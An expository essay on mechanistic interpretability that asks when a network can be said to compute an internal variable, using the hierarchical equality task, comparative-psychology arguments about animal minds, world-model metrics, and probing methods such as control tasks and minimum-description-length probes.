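# When a neural network can be credited with an abstract internal variable, and what simplicity has to do with it

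## What it means for a network to have an internal variable

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the kind of steps and their order. Training then sets the network's weights, the numbers by which each step multiplies its inputs, by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover it, and mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies the numbers a network computes between input and output.

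Papers often report that a network "tracks" the state of a game or "represents" whether a sentence is true. Taken literally, such a report credits the network with an internal variable, a quantity that it computes from its input and then uses to produce its output. The same result can usually also be explained by a surface pattern, meaning a dependence of outputs on input features that needs no shared intermediate quantity. For example, a network that sorts true sentences from false ones might compute something like truth, or it might respond to a few hundred unrelated cues, such as negations and familiar pairings of cities and countries, that happen to give the right answer on every sentence tested.

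### Activations, layers and directions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, between input and output. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations of one layer form a vector called a hidden state, and each entry is a neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that the hidden state at any depth is therefore the encoded input plus everything the layers so far have added to it, so it makes sense to ask what the tenth layer's hidden state carries that the fifth layer's does not.

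A hidden state with *d* entries is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, the activation space. A direction in this space specifies a weighted sum of the neurons' values, and that sum can represent a quantity that no single neuron represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so the first neuron equals 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second. Over the four possible inputs, that neuron takes the values 0, 0.94, −0.34 and 0.60, which match neither input. But 0.94 times the first neuron plus 0.34 times the second gives back the first input, up to rounding. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would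 wrongly conclude that nothing in the hidden layer corresponds to the first input alone.

Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons in large networks often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. This is a major reason researchers now look for variables along directions in activation space more than in individual neurons.

### A task with two rival accounts

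Psychologists have long used a test called hierarchical equality. A subject sees two pairs of items and should answer yes if the items match within both pairs or differ within both, and no otherwise. For example, the correct answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling and a frowning face. It is no for a diamond and a square followed by two smiling faces.

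The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of this test in 1983. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees can pass it, that pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can, and that children as young as two pass only with some symbolic help. The test attracts interest because it requires recognizing a relation between relations, and some psychologists thought that only a mind that works with symbols could pass.

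In the smallest version, each of the four items, A1 to A4, is 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible inputs. This grid gives the right answer to all of them.

| First pair | Second pair 0 0 | Second pair 0 1 | Second pair 1 0 | Second pair 1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1 0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1 1 | yes | no | no | yes |

Suppose a system gets all 16 right. The purest surface-pattern account of its success is that it works like a 16-row table, mapping each complete input directly to its own answer, with nothing in between that represents "same".

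The other account is a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs agree and 0 if they differ. The first gate compares A1 with A2 and outputs B1, "first pair same". The second compares A3 with A4 and outputs B2, "second pair same". The third compares B1 with B2 and outputs the answer. B1 and B2 are internal variables in the full sense, since the circuit computes them from the input and the answer depends on the input only through them.

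Both accounts match the system's answers on all sixteen possible inputs, so more testing cannot separate them. Other procedures also reproduce the grid. One counts the 1s and answers yes if the count is even. Another compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and then compares those two results. So we cannot tell from the system's ordinary behaviour whether it has intermediate quantities at all or, if it does, which ones. Real networks present the same problem. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways, one of them by brittle shortcuts. Choosing between the accounts requires a further criterion.

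Geiger, Harding and Icard build a network by hand that shows what B1 could look like when no part carries a label. Two of its first-layer neurons compute A1 − A2 and A2 − A1, with negative results replaced by zero. Both neurons are at zero if the items are the same, and one of them is at 1 if the items differ. Neither neuron is B1 by itself, but the two are equal exactly when the first pair is the same, so a map from their values to a yes or no recovers the variable. Every claim that a network has an internal variable involves some map like this, and how much freedom to allow the map is a serious problem. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under loose enough mappings almost anything computes almost anything.

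Trained networks are less neatly organized than hand-built ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network on a richer version of the task, and it solved the task perfectly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes each item in this version as a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers found no exact match between B1 and B2 and separate groups of neurons, but they did find one after rotating the hidden state, as in the 20-degree example.

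### What depends on the choice

The table and the circuit agree on every input the table lists, but it matters which is right because they differ on other inputs. Suppose the items are letters and the input is A, A, B, C. The table has no row for this input, so it implies no answer. In the circuit, the first pair is the same and the second pair is different, so the output is no. The rival circuit compares the first item with the third and the second with the fourth. Both pairs are different, so its output is yes. This input therefore distinguishes three accounts that no binary test could separate.

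Geiger, Harding and Icard make the same point about a child who has passed the test with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child runs the three-gate procedure, she should pass with arrows too, because she only has to feed them into the comparison she already makes. If she fails, then whatever stood in for B2 was at best sameness of faces, or sameness within some other limited domain. I think most of the practical interest lies here, because any test of a deployed system covers only a small sample of what the system will meet.

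A second kind of prediction concerns interventions, in which one overwrites some activations during a run and observes how the output changes. Take the input 0, 0, 1, 1, for which B1 and B2 are both 1 and the answer is yes. If the circuit account is right, overwriting whichever activations carry B2 with the value for "different" should change the answer to no. The same intervention should flip the answer on all eight inputs whose second pair is the same, and leave it unchanged on the eight whose second pair already differs. The table account has no B2 to overwrite and is compatible with any result, so it is less informative.

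The third reason to care is control. Someone who has located B2 could, in principle, make the system always treat the second pair as "same" without changing how it handles the first. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural testing cannot support such fine-grained changes, which include removing one capability without damaging others. They also warn that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour, because the effect of a change does not depend only on how accurately the computation was located.

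### Present, used and represented

The word "tracks" can express three different claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

The weakest claim is that one could work out the variable's value from the network's activations. This can be true even if the network doesn't use that information to produce its output. For example, a circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard has two intermediate units. The first computes "first pair same", exactly like B1. The second computes the whole answer directly from all four items, and the output copies this second unit. The circuit gets all 16 inputs right, and its first unit always indicates whether the first pair agrees, but overwriting that first unit doesn't change the output.

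It is a stronger claim to say that the network uses the information, and in the example that claim is false. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, argue the point formally with a network in which a probe (a separate model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations) finds information that by construction plays no causal role. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call the two claims "formation" and "use", and criticize the literature for often conflating them. Formation concerns the path from input to hidden state, and use concerns the path from hidden state to output.

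To say that the network represents the variable adds a standard of correctness. Geiger, Harding and Icard, following earlier work by Harding, require that the internal state carry information, that the network use it, and that the state be able to misrepresent. In the three-gate circuit, misrepresentation occurs if both faces smile, so that A3 and A4 are equal, but we force B2 to 0. B2 then has the value for "different" although the faces are the same, and this makes the circuit's answer wrong.

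This last condition is harder to apply to trained networks. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. It may have a variable for sameness and misrepresent that pair, or it may correctly compute a slightly different variable that equals sameness except on that pair. The second description fits the network's behaviour better, but the first may still be the better explanation, for instance because it is simpler.

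### Description length and linear representation

Description length measures simplicity as the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data given that model, or L(model) + L(data given model). The first term grows with the complexity of the model and the second with its errors. In the binary task, the table takes 16 bits, one per answer, and leaves no errors to list. A circuit of three two-input gates takes 4 bits per gate to specify what the gate does and about 10 more to specify the wiring, or roughly 22 in all, so the table is shorter. If the language for writing down models already has a symbol for XNOR, the circuit is shorter, because only the wiring needs stating. With ten possible items instead of two, the table grows to 10,000 entries, while the circuit is still three comparisons plus a definition of "same". If the system broke the rule on one of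 those inputs, naming the exception would add about 14 bits to L(data given model), and the circuit would still be far shorter than the table.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode variables as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction encoded gender. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three senses of "linear": a simple linear probe can read the concept, adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state can steer the output, and the hidden state as a whole is a sum of such directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family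 of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are linear, and the weak version is that some are. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version, including small recurrent networks that encode an item's position by the size of a vector, in concentric shells, and language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The circle is debatable, because it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and Geiger, Harding and Icard count it as a multidimensional linear feature. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose tying each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs, and saying whether the claim is about formation or use. That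 seems right, and it suits a question about particular variables such as B1 better than a general law would.

### The views in dispute

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what further criterion should settle a case like the table and the circuit. On the behavioural view, the right pattern of successes and failures over a wide enough range of inputs can be enough to justify positing a variable. On the decodability view, a network has a variable if a probe can read it from the activations. On the causal view, changes to the relevant activations must alter the output as the hypothesised algorithm implies. Researchers often test this with interchange interventions, which replace part of one input's activations with those produced by another input. On a fourth view, a network has a variable if positing it shortens the total description of what the network does. Philosophical accounts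 of representation tend to combine conditions, for example that a state carries information, that the system uses it, and that it can be wrong.

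## The view that behaviour can justify positing a variable

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have long had to argue about variables they cannot observe directly. If a chimpanzee believes that a rival can see some food, researchers can infer the belief only from what the chimpanzee does. So the field has developed careful arguments about when an animal's responses to different situations are enough to justify positing an inner state. Several of these arguments apply to neural networks too, with the same weaknesses.

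### One variable in place of many links

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, treats mind-reading as a special kind of behaviour-reading, because an animal that works out what another animal sees or wants has only the other's behaviour and surroundings to go on. He then asks when behaviour-reading becomes mind-reading. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, Whiten concedes that separate stimulus-response rules can always replace the mental explanation, but argues that as the behaviour gets more complex, the rules become less economical than an "intervening variable", an inner state that sits between many stimuli and many responses.

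Positing a variable such as thirst can reduce the number of links needed to explain behaviour. Suppose hours without drinking, dry food and an injection of salt each affect three responses in a rat: how much it drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, and how bitter the water can get before it stops drinking. Linking every cause directly to every response takes 3 × 3 = 9 links. If all three causes work through thirst, there are three links in and three out, or 6. In general, *m* causes and *n* responses need *m* × *n* links without the variable and *m* + *n* with it, so ten causes and ten responses need 100 links without it and 20 with it. With two of each, the variable saves no links, and with a single response it adds one.

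The argument for a thirst variable depends on the results that the psychologist's simpler diagram rules out, since having fewer links is not in itself evidence about the rat. If salt and dry food act only through thirst, then a dose of salt that makes the rat drink as much as a certain meal does should also have the same effect as that meal on lever pressing and tolerance of bitterness. Nine separate links would allow any combination of results. Repeated matches would therefore follow from the one-variable account but would be a coincidence if the nine links were separate.

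### Why a second response matters

In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober turns the comparison into a test by proposing an empirical procedure for choosing between a model that posits variables between observed causes and effects and one that doesn't. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) gives the structure of the argument in a few diagrams.

Two models could explain how a single stimulus, S, leads to a single response, R. In one, S causes an inner state, I, which causes R. In the other, S causes R directly. Data on how often R follows S cannot distinguish between these models, because the probabilities linking S to I and I to R can always be set to reproduce the observed frequency.

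On the first model, the stimulus S causes I, and I causes two measured responses, R1 and R2. On the second, S causes each response by its own route. We can tell the models apart by checking whether the responses are still correlated when S is held constant. If the routes are separate, then among trials with the same stimulus, knowing whether R1 occurred doesn't help predict R2. Philosophers say that S "screens off" one response from the other. If both responses depend on I, and S leaves some uncertainty about I, then R1 gives evidence about the state of I, and therefore about R2.

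Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say the stimulus switches I on in half of the trials, and each response has a 90% chance when I is on and a 10% chance when it is off. Each response then occurs in 50% of trials. Separate routes would produce both together in 25% of trials, but the shared state produces both in 41%. The general formula for the gap is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a*₁ − *a*₀)(*b*₁ − *b*₀),

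where *p* is the chance that the stimulus switches I on, *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the chances of R1 with I on and off, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the same for R2.

Sober bases this choice on likelihood rather than parsimony. The law of likelihood says that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes that evidence more probable. Parsimony might lead someone to remove I from the one-response model, where the data don't favour either model. With two responses, the data can favour the model with the extra variable, even though it is less simple. Sober is sceptical of the separate idea that simpler theories are more probable before any evidence comes in.

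The 1998 paper applies the procedure to two experiments. In the first, a conditioning regimen leads to response generalisation, in which the effects of training one response spread to others. A shared state gives a reason to expect this spread that wholly separate links do not. The second concerns whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning beliefs about what others see, know or want.

### Tunnels and trapdoors

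Sober later developed the chimpanzee case using two experiments that Alicia Melis and colleagues published in 2006, which Andrews (2016) describes in *Snipping or Editing?*. In the first, chimpanzees could steal food through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and they overwhelmingly chose the opaque one. In the second, they overwhelmingly chose a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. Either result could come from a simple learned association, such as one between silence and successful stealing.

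Sober proposes giving the same animals both choices close together in time. Once the stimuli are fixed, a chimpanzee's tunnel and trapdoor choices should be positively correlated if it thinks about what its competitor will notice, and uncorrelated if it has two unrelated associations. But if nearly every animal makes the right choice every time, there is hardly any variation to correlate, so the test would need harder versions of both tasks or a great many trials.

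Andrews's deeper objection is that a behaviour-reader could also have a single concept that covers both tasks, such as "detection", in the thin sense in which litmus paper detects acid. It might have learned that stealing works when it goes undetected, whether it was hiding behind a rock or suppressing a food call. Its choices in the two tasks would then correlate too. The experiment could therefore show that something connects the two responses without showing that it is a belief about another mind. A fluctuating level of attention might also produce a correlation.

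How much this matters depends on what is being claimed. Andrews distinguishes a strong demand from a weak one. The strong demand is for evidence that the variable is specifically about mental states, and the weak demand is for evidence that the animal uses some variable between stimulus and response. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, sceptics about chimpanzee mind-reading, come close to the weak version in a 2007 paper she quotes. They accept that treating perceptually different behaviour patterns as instances of one abstract class would count as positing a mental-state variable. For a network that compares shapes, meeting the weak demand is enough to show that it has an internal variable, but not that the variable is sameness.

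### A version that does use parsimony

Sober gives another argument in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, one that relies partly on simplicity. The data come from experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one. The subordinate tends to go for food that an opaque barrier hides from the dominant, but shows no such preference when the barrier is transparent. It also prefers food that the dominant did not see anyone hide.

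Sober compares two models of these results. One has a single variable, whether the subordinate believes that the dominant saw the food, and two adjustable probabilities of taking the food. The other has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present when the food was placed, with six adjustable probabilities. The Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC, scores a model as

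log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. The six-parameter model fits at least as well, but it pays four extra points of penalty. To win, it must therefore make the data more than *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable. Sober uses the models as illustrations and leaves open which one gets the better score on the actual results.

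AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data, and Sober stresses that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. So a win for the two-parameter model is a reason to predict with it, and only indirectly a reason to think that the chimpanzee has the variable. Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, draws a similar line: model selection helps explain the advantages of intervening variables, but it does not provide a method of testing for them. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) also argues that Sober's approach fails to answer the sceptics, who point out that mind-readers and behaviour-readers respond to the same observable cues. (The paper finds a better use for model selection in asking which models of behaviour would serve the chimpanzees themselves.)

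The two arguments also rest on opposite assumptions. To estimate his parameters, Sober assumes that the physical situation completely determines the chimpanzee's belief. In the correlation test, that assumption makes *p* equal to 0 or 1, and the gap between the two models disappears. Neural networks are usually deterministic, since the complete input fixes every activation, so a behavioural test for them needs a different basis. Grouping different inputs together as "the same stimulus" could restore some variation, but any correlation might then come from a feature of the input that the grouping ignored.

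### States inferred from continuations

The theory of formal languages contains a deterministic version of the thirst argument. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that moves from state to state as it reads symbols. Given a set of permitted sequences, the Myhill-Nerode theorem identifies the states of the smallest automaton that accepts exactly those sequences. Two beginnings of sequences lead to the same state if and only if they can be completed by the same continuations. Similarly, in the deterministic version of the thirst argument, different causes that produce the same inner state must lead to the same later responses.

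In the binary equality task, the grid of answers is enough to derive the variable B1, "first pair same", if we assume that the system reads the items in order. The rows for first pairs 0 0 and 1 1 are identical, and so are the rows for 0 1 and 1 0. This gives two states after the first pair, which are the two values of B1. For a system that reads the first and third items before the others, the same reasoning gives "first item equals third" instead.

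Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this theorem to build metrics for whether a sequence model has recovered the states of the world behind its training data. The metrics test whether sequences leading to the same state get the same continuations, and whether sequences leading to different states get different ones. In their navigation example, which uses New York taxi routes, the state is roughly the taxi's location. Two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination should leave the same onward routes open. If a model allows a turn after one but rejects it after the other, its continuations depend on how the taxi got there.

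A weaker test would only check whether each next turn is legal. A model can do well on this test without keeping track of location, because many corners allow the same next turns and differ only in which turns are legal several blocks later. Vafa and colleagues tested models on games, logic puzzles and navigation. In all three domains the models did well on existing diagnostics, but the new metrics showed that their implicit world models were far less coherent than they had appeared. This incoherence could cause failures when a model was used for a related but subtly different task.

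These results show that behavioural evidence can count against a variable as well as for it. They are weaker as proof that a variable is absent, because a network might compute the taxi's location and also respond to the route, and the metrics would then record a failure even though the variable is there. The measurement also requires a cut-off between accepted and rejected continuations, since a language model gives nearly every continuation some probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work with adversarial sequences, which are selected to expose failures, and avoids relying on such sensitive thresholds. Searching for failures is a more demanding test than averaging over ordinary inputs, because a single illegal continuation of a legal sequence shows that the model has not fully recovered the rules.

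Passing the test would not prove that the network computes the variable either. The theorem describes the smallest automaton, and a larger one with duplicate states can accept exactly the same sequences. A transformer can also process the earlier symbols again at every step, so it could in principle give two routes the same continuations without computing a common quantity for both.

### Refitting a model to new tasks

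*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), on which Vafa also worked, looks at what a model readily learns next. A foundation model is a model trained on a large body of data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Its outputs may be of a different kind from the states of the world model that it supposedly contains, which makes direct comparison difficult. The study gets around this with an "inductive bias probe". (The name is unfortunate here, because this probe does not read a property off the activations.)

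The researchers construct a small synthetic dataset whose answers are consistent with the proposed world model, fit the foundation model to it, and record how the fitted model extrapolates to other inputs. They repeat this with many datasets and study the extrapolations together to find the foundation model's inductive bias, meaning the functions it tends to learn. If the model has learned the proposed states, these functions should be consistent with them, for example by giving similar answers for inputs that share a state.

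Planetary orbits are the main physical example. Someone who trains a model on orbits might hope it acquires a bias towards Newtonian mechanics, in which a few quantities, such as masses and distances, determine the forces. In the study, models trained on orbital trajectories predicted those trajectories well but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when the researchers adapted them to new physics tasks. So accurate prediction of orbits is poor evidence that a model has force as a variable, even though a physicist would naturally use force to explain the same predictions.

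This test is harder than giving the model more of the same orbits, and it probably comes closer to what people mean when they say that a model has understood something. But refitting changes the model being studied. The refitted model may compute a quantity that the original did not use, or fail to use one that the original did, so the result is most directly evidence about what the model can draw on when learning something new.

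### Two gearboxes with the same behaviour

The standard objection to all of these arguments is that two different mechanisms can behave identically. *Gears vs Behavior*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with two closed gearboxes. Each has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, but one contains three gears and the other five. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so in both boxes the last gear turns the same way as the first. The gears in between do not affect the overall ratio. A statistical model fitted to hundreds of thousands of measurements could predict the wheel's motion almost perfectly without providing any evidence of how many gears are in the box.

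The natural reply is to test untried inputs. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the example of a crank that people have only ever turned by hand, until someone attaches a motor. Real gears have friction and slack, so the five-gear box might well behave differently at high speed. Behaviour can also rule out classes of mechanism. If the wheel's motion depends only on the crank's current motion, the box probably has no flywheel, or at most a small one.

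Background knowledge further narrows the possible explanations. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined those results with facts about how people make dice, such as the likelihood that the last cut is the least even. He concluded that the white die was slightly short along the axis between 3 and 4, and that the pips had shifted its centre of mass. Measuring the original die with callipers would test the first claim.

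In the equality task, a single input made of letters was enough to distinguish the table from the two circuits. Correct answers on more new inputs quickly strengthen the evidence against the table, because guessing would get 20 right in a row only about once in a million attempts.

Some rivals to the three-gate circuit give the same output as it does on every possible input. For example, a network could have one component that detects when both pairs match and another that detects when neither does, each making its own comparisons, and output yes if either component is active. This network always follows the rule, but it has no single B1 on which the answer depends. Telling it apart from the three-gate circuit requires looking at the activations or intervening on them.

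## The view that a variable is present if it can be read from the activations

The most direct way to look inside a network is to train a probe on its activations. According to the decodability view, the network has a variable for a property if a probe can predict that property well. Belinkov (2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word embeddings in *Probing Classifiers*, and it soon became a standard way to examine language models. Researchers debated what a probe's success means between 2019 and 2021, and the main checks used today come from that debate.

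### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe, researchers freeze the network's weights, run the network on inputs for which they already know the property, and save the hidden states at one layer. They then train the probe to predict the property from those states and test it on inputs left out of its training.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the simplest kind of probe. It turns a hidden state *h* into softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives the correct label. They placed probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict which object a picture showed. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The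 error fell at almost every step through the network, to 31% after the last block.

No layer can add information about the picture that the pixels lacked, so the improvement must come from how the information is represented. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the same information, but nobody could recognize the lion from it quickly enough to escape.

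Supporters of probing care how easily a variable can be read partly because a later layer could pick up in one step anything that a linear probe can read. Like a linear probe, a layer starts from weighted sums, and the last layer of a classifier is linear. Belinkov quotes early researchers who worried that a more complex probe might infer features that the network doesn't use. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) draw on philosophical theories of representation called informational theories, on which a state can represent something only if it carries information about it. They take accurate probes as evidence that the activations of language models carry such information.

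In the equality task, a linear rule that receives only the raw items A1 and A2 can correctly classify at most three of their four combinations as matching or not. The hand-built network described earlier converts this information into a form that a linear probe can always read correctly, because the two neurons that compare A1 with A2 add up to 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

### When the probe does the work

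A probe with a hidden layer would also always be right on the raw items, because it could learn the comparison itself. We could therefore learn nothing about the network from its success. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves the whole input. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the same worry about a network trained on Othello moves, since a probe that could recover the moves and learn the rules could work out the board itself.

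Probes can work well even on untrained networks. Alain and Bengio probed a handwritten-digit classifier before training it, and its layers of random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Restricting probes to linear ones helps, but a network that only matches surface patterns can still pass this test for an abstract variable. Suppose a network solves the equality task like a 16-row table, with one neuron for each row that switches on only for that row's input. A linear probe can read "first pair same" perfectly by adding up the activations of the eight neurons whose rows begin with a matching pair.

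### Control tasks and selectivity

To fix this, Hewitt and Liang measured how well the same probe does on labels that we have no reason to expect the network to encode. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

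These results are for the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence it appears in.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe is only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its extra accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units restores much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

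Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the word is a strong clue to its part of speech.

The table network fails the same check. If each of the 16 inputs is randomly labeled yes or no, a linear probe on the table's neurons can learn those labels perfectly too, so the probe's selectivity is zero. The hand-built network's four comparison neurons have only nine distinct states across the 16 inputs. A probe must make the same prediction for inputs that share a state, so no probe of any size could average more than about 80% accuracy on random labels.

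Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise badly. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported another problem with selectivity. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. A random tag is still a function of the word, which the model encodes, so a probe can predict the tag from information in the activations.

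I think both objections limit what selectivity means without making it useless. Selectivity measures how far a probe could have succeeded by one particular shortcut, which researchers have to choose. Belinkov notes that word-by-word random labels have no obvious counterpart for properties of whole sentences.

### Description length as a measure of effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. Bob doesn't start with the probe, however, so the total must also include the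 bits needed to convey it.

Their online code gets the probe to Bob without ever sending its weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, random starting weights and training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with no compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

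*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states),

where *K* is the number of possible labels, *t*ᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on those *t*ᵢ labels.

Here is an invented example with two layers, A and B, and 800 labels, each "same" or "different". Each probability is the geometric mean, over the block, of the probabilities that the current probe assigns to the correct labels.

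| Labels sent | Probability, layer A | Bits, layer A | Probability, layer B | Bits, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.75 | 166 |
| Total | | 160 | | 513 |

Suppose that after training on all 800 labels, both probes classify 97% of new examples correctly and typically give the correct label a probability of 0.95. The layers tie on accuracy, but layer A's codelength is less than a third of layer B's because its probe found the pattern within 100 examples. If Bob had started with the finished probe, encoding the labels would have taken about 59 bits for either layer. Voita and Titov interpret the remaining bits, about 100 for A and 454 for B, as the description length of the probe. Codelength therefore adds the errors that remain to the effort of extraction, in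 the same way as L(data given model) + L(model).

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
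| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at that layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar codelengths. This method also prunes the probe during training. In the probe for layer 1, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 on the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 on the random ones.

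Codelength also distinguishes the table network from the hand-built one. In the table network, each row has its own neuron, so a probe trained on some rows has no basis for predicting the rest, and every new row adds about a full bit to the codelength. In the hand-built network, the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples.

A short code still doesn't prove that training produced the variable, since some properties are easy to extract from almost any encoding of the input. In a separate tagging experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but gave the layers above them random weights. The codelength at layer 1 was 294 thousand bits with random weights, compared with 192 thousand for the trained model and 462 thousand for the word vectors alone. Random mixing of context therefore accounted for more than half of layer 1's apparent benefit.

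### An invertible encoder loses nothing

Pimentel and colleagues questioned whether probing makes sense. They argued that if the aim is to measure how much information a hidden state *R* contains about a property *T*, the natural quantity is the mutual information I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*), which is how much knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*. If a probe has average loss *L*, the mutual information is at least H(*T*) − *L*. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so one should always use the best probe available, however complex. On this account, there is no difference between finding the property in the representation and learning the task.

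The argument then turns against probing. BERT, another language model from 2018, almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. Processing data can never increase mutual information. It follows that

I(*T*; sentence) ≥ I(*T*; BERT(sentence)) ≥ I(*T*; sentence),

where the second step holds because inverting BERT is also a form of processing. The two quantities are therefore equal. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this before training a probe. The same is true of an encrypted copy of the sentence.

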